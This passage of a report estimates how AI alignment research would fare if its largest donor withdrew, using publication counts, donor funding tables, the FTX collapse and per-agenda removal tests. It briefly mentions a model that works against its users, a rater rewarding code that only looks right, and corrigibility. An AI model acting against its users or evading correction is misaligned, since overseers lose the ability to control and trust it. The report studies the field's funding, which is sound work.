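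The gap can distort trends as well as totals. Suppose alignment researchers publish 400 works at conferences and 600 elsewhere in one year, and 700 at conferences and 300 elsewhere three years later. A database that counted only the conference works would show growth of 75%, though the total was 1,000 in both years. After funding is withdrawn, publication could shift towards conferences or away from them. People who needed university jobs would have more reason to write conference papers, while those who had moved to companies might stop publishing.

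An evaluator would have to build a separate collection from forum archives and company research pages. Forum posts have dates and usually list co-authors and the people who helped. But some authors use pseudonyms, and posts range from a year's research to an afternoon's speculation. The evaluator could count only posts that report an experiment, a proof or a dataset, and have two people independently classify a sample to see how often they agree. Work that also appears as a conference paper should count only once.

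This would still miss research that companies keep secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's use of AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. If a company's alignment researchers work under similar restrictions, they may publish less while their research continues.

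### When AI systems do the research

Counts of papers and authors are becoming much less reliable measures of how many people are committed to a field, because AI systems now do part of the research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

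The first figures came out in September 2026. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic added that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. The figures cover all the company's AI research, most of which isn't about alignment, and universities and nonprofits may use AI less.

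Output per researcher has risen too. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that research output didn't necessarily rise as much, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good as the old, a researcher's output more than doubled in every model Kwa tried. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling.

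If output per alignment researcher doubled in the same way, the field could lose half its researchers after its funder left and still publish as many papers as before. Adjusting the paper count for productivity would reveal the loss, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much faster alignment researchers work.

Author counts can mislead in the opposite direction. A researcher who once needed two students to run experiments may now use AI agents instead, and scientific papers rarely list AI systems as authors. Author lists would then get shorter and the co-authorship network sparser even if no established researcher had left. An evaluator unaware of this might blame the end of the funding. The comparison group should therefore be machine-learning researchers who use AI about as much and have never depended on alignment's donors.

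However, having fewer students on each project would be a loss if the field still needed people. Universities and companies train future senior researchers by giving them junior work. AI may also take over some of the senior work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was better than the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. If progress continues, the field could keep producing results with very few new recruits, and an evaluator would have to decide whether it still counted as self-sustaining.

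Measuring people and machines separately is safest. For people, the evaluator can count new doctoral students, salaried posts and the years that researchers stay, none of which rises merely because each person writes more papers. For machines, the nearest equivalent to a salary is the computing power someone pays for. KSL reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it classed work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally.

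The share covers only one week at one company, but it is worth tracking. If a company keeps it steady or raises it as its total computing power grows, the company is putting more of its own resources into safety without help from donors. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from within the company. If they can publish their findings, the share will be much better evidence than a figure the company calculates itself.

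## AI alignment: citations, funders and the effect of a withdrawal

If donors stopped funding AI alignment, machine-learning researchers outside the field might continue its work, but probably only the parts they find useful. Their citations are the best evidence of which parts those are. The published maps of the literature are less useful than they could be because they don't separate these citations from those made by alignment researchers.

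### Mapping the literature

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained software to find articles on AI safety in a database of hundreds of millions of publications. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 were published from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

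ETO chose a very broad definition and warns of false positives. The newer tables in ETO's *AI safety* rank companies by their number of articles from 2019 to 2024. The top ten includes Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The two versions are also inconsistent. American organisations contributed to 30% of the articles in the first version, or about 13,500, but to only 11,829 in the second, although it covers a later period and American output was growing. ETO probably changed its data or software in between, so comparing the two would show a decline that never happened.

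*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a narrower count, from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a language model to classify 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract, and the model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. AI safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022 and 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS.

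The researchers then searched the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. They found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. The known safety community's output had grown thirtyfold, while everyone else's had grown about 200-fold, from 4 papers to 804.

Some of the 804 may be less independent than they look, because their authors may have received a known donor's money as a regrant. The study itself, for example, credits BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants. BlueDot had received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

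#### Citations from outside

ETO's averages can be used to estimate roughly how many citations come from outsiders. The 45,000 articles were cited about 1.26 million times. If all those citations came from within the set, each article would have to cite 28 of the others on average. That would fill most of the reference list in many papers, so many of the citations probably come from elsewhere. But the definition is so broad that many of the cited articles are ordinary machine learning, and we can learn little about alignment from their popularity.

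*How much of ML research is about AI safety* leaves citation links for future work, but its data would support a better measurement. An evaluator could check which papers at the 2025 and 2026 conferences cite the 370 safety papers from 2024. About 93% of the papers at those later conferences are not about safety, but they will supply a far smaller share of the citations. That share could be compared with the share of citations that a neighbouring speciality, such as fairness, receives from outside its own field. It would also help to separate the 2024 safety papers linked to a safety organisation from those without a link, since outsiders may cite only the unlinked papers.

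### A method that spread by itself

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method from alignment research that companies adopted for their own reasons. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B is

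1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores one point more than B, the chance is 73%. The developers then train the original model to give answers that score highly.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them on safety teams, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code. As late as February 2022, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya 2022) treated reward learning, the wider family of such methods, as one of its three areas. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Other companies adopted the method because people prefer a chatbot that does what they ask.

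Companies would keep collecting human preferences even if every alignment donor withdrew, which makes this work a successful case of absorption. However, the researchers who developed RLHF also wanted to know how to supervise systems whose work people can't judge. If a model writes a program too long for anyone to check, a rater may reward it for merely looking right. The conference data include 457 papers on alignment training but only 164 on scalable oversight, which deals with this problem. Companies have some interest in solving it because customers want programs that work, but they can sell a great deal before they do.

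An evaluator can follow the method by tracing citations of the 2017 paper. Those citations should also lead to descendants with other names, such as direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model. To find out whether the original question survived, the evaluator has to read a sample of the citing papers and count those that test what happens when human judgement is unreliable.

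### A neighbouring field without customers

Research on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill a large part of humanity, shares donors with alignment but is much less useful to companies. The first systematic bibliometric review of this research, published in 2025, grouped papers by shared references and found that output had grown from about 10 documents in 2010 to over 150 in 2023. AI accounted for about a quarter of a typical year's output, or perhaps 40 documents in 2023, while ETO's total averages 7,500 a year. So very little of what ETO counts belongs to the catastrophic risk literature from which many alignment donors took their ideas.

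The rest of that field may be losing its funding. Some of its researchers complain that donors have moved to AI. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption, had to cut many of its programmes in 2025. That year the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor to both fields, gave 86% of its money to AI and 7% to biological risks, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

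An evaluator should follow the clusters on food, volcanoes and governance for the next few years. If they shrink, the parts of alignment that no company needs would probably shrink too if funders withdrew. The analogy is imperfect because interest in AI is growing so fast that even the least commercial questions in the field attract students.

### Who pays for alignment

Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Manifund, a platform for small grants, estimates how much it and other donors give to AI safety, in millions of dollars:

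| Donor | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
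| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Four smaller donors | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |
| Total | 566 | 100% | 1,852 | 100% |

The concentration index falls from 0.54 to 0.33, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized donors to three. Without Coefficient, the other donors would still give $852 million in 2026, more than all donors gave in 2025.

That is encouraging, but much of the 2026 column consists of plans. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its grants in this area by 1 November. Its programme also covers biological threats, cyber-attacks and AI's effects on young people, so alignment may get only a small part. The figure for Longview comes from a hiring page that is no longer online. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors had all been in the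 field for a long time, and that AI's prominence had brought in few new ones.

Coefficient's own growth is better documented. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. But a commitment can cover several years. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Together, these grants add $138 million to the 2026 total but only about $58 million to a year's spending.

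Several grantees depend on Coefficient more than the total suggests. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, about as much as all the other donors in the table gave in 2025. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* calls Coefficient the sole funder "to start", with plans to raise money elsewhere later. FAR.AI, another research organisation, may also depend heavily on Coefficient, although *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names it as one of five principal supporters for 2025. Longterm Wiki (2026) reproduces a grant record showing $28.7 million from Coefficient over three years. If FAR.AI counted that grant in full and its total was not well above $30 million, the other four supporters gave at most a little over $1 million between them.

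#### Governments and companies

The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the largest public programme specifically for alignment. Its first round awarded £27 million to 60 projects. Not all of this was government money, as OpenAI provided £5.6 million and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* promised another round in the summer of 2026. A later notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely that year, though the institute expects to make other academic grants.

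In October 2026 the British government allocated the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The announcement doesn't show how much of that is for alignment. At about $1.33 to the pound, the two sums come to $196 million. Even if all of it were public money and the institute spent it in a single year, it would add only a tenth to what donors expect to give. Two American agencies, DARPA and the NSF, also contribute through a joint programme, AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per award.

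AI companies don't publish what they spend on alignment, so an estimate has to start from their staff. McAleese counted 163 technical safety researchers at companies in 2025. If each cost between $1 million and $3 million in pay and computing power, which is a guess, companies spent between $163 million and $489 million. Including this spending in the 2025 total would lower Coefficient's share from 72% to 56% at the low end of the estimate or 39% at the high end.

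### Removing Coefficient

These figures are enough for a crude funder-removal test, on four assumptions:

1. Manifund's estimates are correct, and no money appears in two rows. Manifund says that some does, but not enough to change the overall picture.
2. Grantees spend each commitment in the year they receive it.
3. When Coefficient leaves, nobody else gives more or less than before.
4. Companies, where the calculation includes them, spend the amounts guessed above.

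| Money counted | Taken out | Total before | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors, 2025 | Coefficient | $566 million | 28% |
| Donors and companies at $1 million per researcher, 2025 | Coefficient | $729 million | 44% |
| Donors and companies at $3 million per researcher, 2025 | Coefficient | $1,055 million | 61% |
| Donors, 2026 | Coefficient | $1,852 million | 46% |
| Donors and both British sums, 2026 | Coefficient | $2,048 million | 51% |
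| Donors, 2026 | Coefficient and Moskovitz's other gifts | $1,852 million | 44% |
| Donors, 2026 | The same, and the OpenAI Foundation | $1,852 million | 31% |

The sixth row is included because Moskovitz also pays for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and promised about $5 million to Lightcone Commons, so all three sources would shrink if he lost his fortune. The last row shows what would happen if a fall in the value of AI companies also stopped the OpenAI Foundation's grants.

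The same test gives a very different result when applied to papers instead of money. Of about 2,300 conference papers on safety, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, so 95% would remain without it. Removing the roughly 600 papers linked to any known safety organisation or funder would leave 74%. Part of the gap comes from missing acknowledgements, and the count may miss papers that use Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient. But much of Coefficient's money goes to training, security and nonprofits whose researchers don't write for these conferences. The paper test therefore covers safety research within mainstream machine learning, while the money test covers the organisations that donors built.

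Others would have to replace 63% of Coefficient's money, or $630 million a year, to keep the donors' total at 80% of its 2026 level. They may have that much. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a Coefficient grantmaker, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that too few people can advise them. Someone who is hiring grantmakers has a reason to emphasise the shortage, but Manifund's estimates imply that Coefficient employs 75 of the roughly 140 full-time-equivalent staff at the listed donors. If those staff left when Coefficient withdrew its money, new donors would find it harder to spend theirs.

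A withdrawal would also take years to appear in the data. If Coefficient made its last three-year grants at the end of 2026, they would run until the end of 2029, and the first papers suitable for judging the field without its funding would come out in 2033.

### The collapse of FTX

Alignment research suddenly lost a large donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times report that FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. That figure overstates the loss to alignment research, because $500 million of it was spent on Anthropic shares, which the bankruptcy administrators later resold to other investors.

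Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the staff of the Future Fund, FTX's programme for grants to benefit humanity's long-term future, had resigned. The fund had by then committed about $160 million across all subjects. It had earmarked $30 million for AI safety.

Some grantees never got their money. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reports that a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science had to leave Cambridge. Others had been paid but didn't know whether they could keep the money, because American law lets a bankrupt company reclaim certain payments made in the 90 days before it filed, and in some cases in the two years before. Grantees who set the money aside in case FTX's creditors claimed it were hardly better off than those who had received nothing.

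Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply for help and recommended $753,162 for individuals who needed to change their career plans. It recorded its support for organisations separately, so that sum can't be used to calculate a replacement ratio. Four new grantmaking bodies committed $8.5–9.7 million within about a year, but some of it was not for AI and some may not have been new money. Longview very roughly estimated that donors it knew of would add $20–100 million for AI safety in 2024. Dividing that estimate by the $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked gives a replacement ratio between 0.7 and 3.3.

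Most of that money might have come anyway, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because it would make losing a donor look like the cause of this almost eightfold increase. The Future Fund was also a poor stand-in for a founding funder, because it had existed for less than a year, few people had built careers on its grants, and Open Philanthropy was still there to help.

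It would be fairer to compare the Future Fund's grantees with each other. Some had received their full grants by November 2022, while others who had been promised similar grants were still waiting. Both groups experienced the same boom, so if more of the paid group still work on alignment, losing the money probably caused the difference. The paid group's fear of having to repay their grants would shrink the gap, while the fund may have paid its favourite projects first, which could widen it. An archived list of the fund's grants survives, but the evaluator would need to get payment dates from the grantees.

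### Whether company and government demand is enough

Some people think alignment no longer needs its founders, because companies can't sell AI systems that ignore instructions and governments can't let them cause disasters. The conference data support this view, since 84% of the 2026 safety papers had no link to a known safety organisation or funder. The field also still attracts support. In October 2026 the chip-maker NVIDIA promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

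However, such support can be short-lived even when there is no shortage of money in AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, set up a safety fund of over $10 million in 2023. It announced no new grantees between December 2025 and November 2026, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down. The Alignment Project's second round did not open when the institute had said it would.

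Sceptics reply that companies will pay for the alignment research that improves their products and let the rest disappear. The conference papers fit that prediction fairly well. Of these papers, 81% are about interpretability, alignment training, robustness to deliberate attacks, red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) or safeguards. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and rational choice mean for an AI system, has 27 papers in eight years. Control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its users, has 9.

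But small numbers at these conferences are weak evidence of neglect, because researchers in both subjects publish much of their work elsewhere. Commercial usefulness can also change. A company with one chatbot had little need for control research, but Anthropic now relies on AI agents for much of its own research and has good reasons to pay for it. Interpretability is harder for the sceptics to explain, because it is the largest group, with 657 papers, though few products seem to depend on it.

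Research on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, has little support. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which belongs to the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Companies may pay for some of this work because they want products that users can stop, but they have less reason to pay for theory about systems that don't exist yet.

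Demand from companies and governments would probably keep a large body of safety research going, which is a good deal more than machine translation had in 1966. The sceptics are still right that a healthy total could hide the end of particular agendas, as in this invented field:

| Agenda | Yearly budget | Founder's share | Left without the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | $600 million | 5% | $570 million |
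| Interpretability | $300 million | 40% | $180 million |
| Alignment theory | $100 million | 90% | $10 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | 24% | $760 million |

The field as a whole keeps 76% of its funding, but theory keeps only 10% of its own. If companies then spent 50% more on preference training, the field's total funding would reach $1,045 million, more than before the founder left, but theory would still have $10 million.

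### Testing one agenda at a time

Evaluators should therefore run the removal test separately for each agenda. They should settle the list of agendas before any funder withdraws, because researchers who lose their funding will have a reason to describe their work in whatever terms the next funder prefers.

Trace, an open database run by Manifund (2026), already holds part of the data. By November 2026 it covered $3.5 billion of AI safety funding and more than 4,900 grants, up from $2.8 billion and about 4,500 grants when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August. Some of the increase is probably older funding that Manifund found later, so an evaluator should download the whole database again for each comparison. AI software assigned most of the subject labels, and the amounts for donors that publish little are guesses. Trace itemises only 9% of the giving by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities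 Fund.

| Needed for each agenda | Available now | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments, traced to the original donor | Trace and donors' own lists | Unpublished grants, end dates and checked subject labels |
| Company spending | Headcounts, and Anthropic's use of computing power in one week | Staff and computing power by agenda at several companies |
| Who pays each researcher | Staff pages | The source of each salary |
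| Papers and their outside readers | 2,328 classified conference papers | Forum posts, company reports and citation links |
| A comparison group | The Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals, of which it funded 60 | The other 41 applicants' later work and funding |

With these data, an evaluator could estimate what share of each agenda's salaries would continue without Coefficient, and check whether people outside the agenda use its results. Preference training would almost certainly pass both tests. The outcome for interpretability is hard to guess, and Resolution's work would fail today because it has no other funder.

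Testing each agenda separately would still miss the damage that the loss of one does to another. Researchers borrow ideas from other agendas, so losing a small theoretical group could slow a large commercial one some years later. Citations between agendas would give some warning of this. If interpretability papers regularly cite alignment theory, the evaluator should mark interpretability as partly dependent on the founder, even if companies pay all its salaries.
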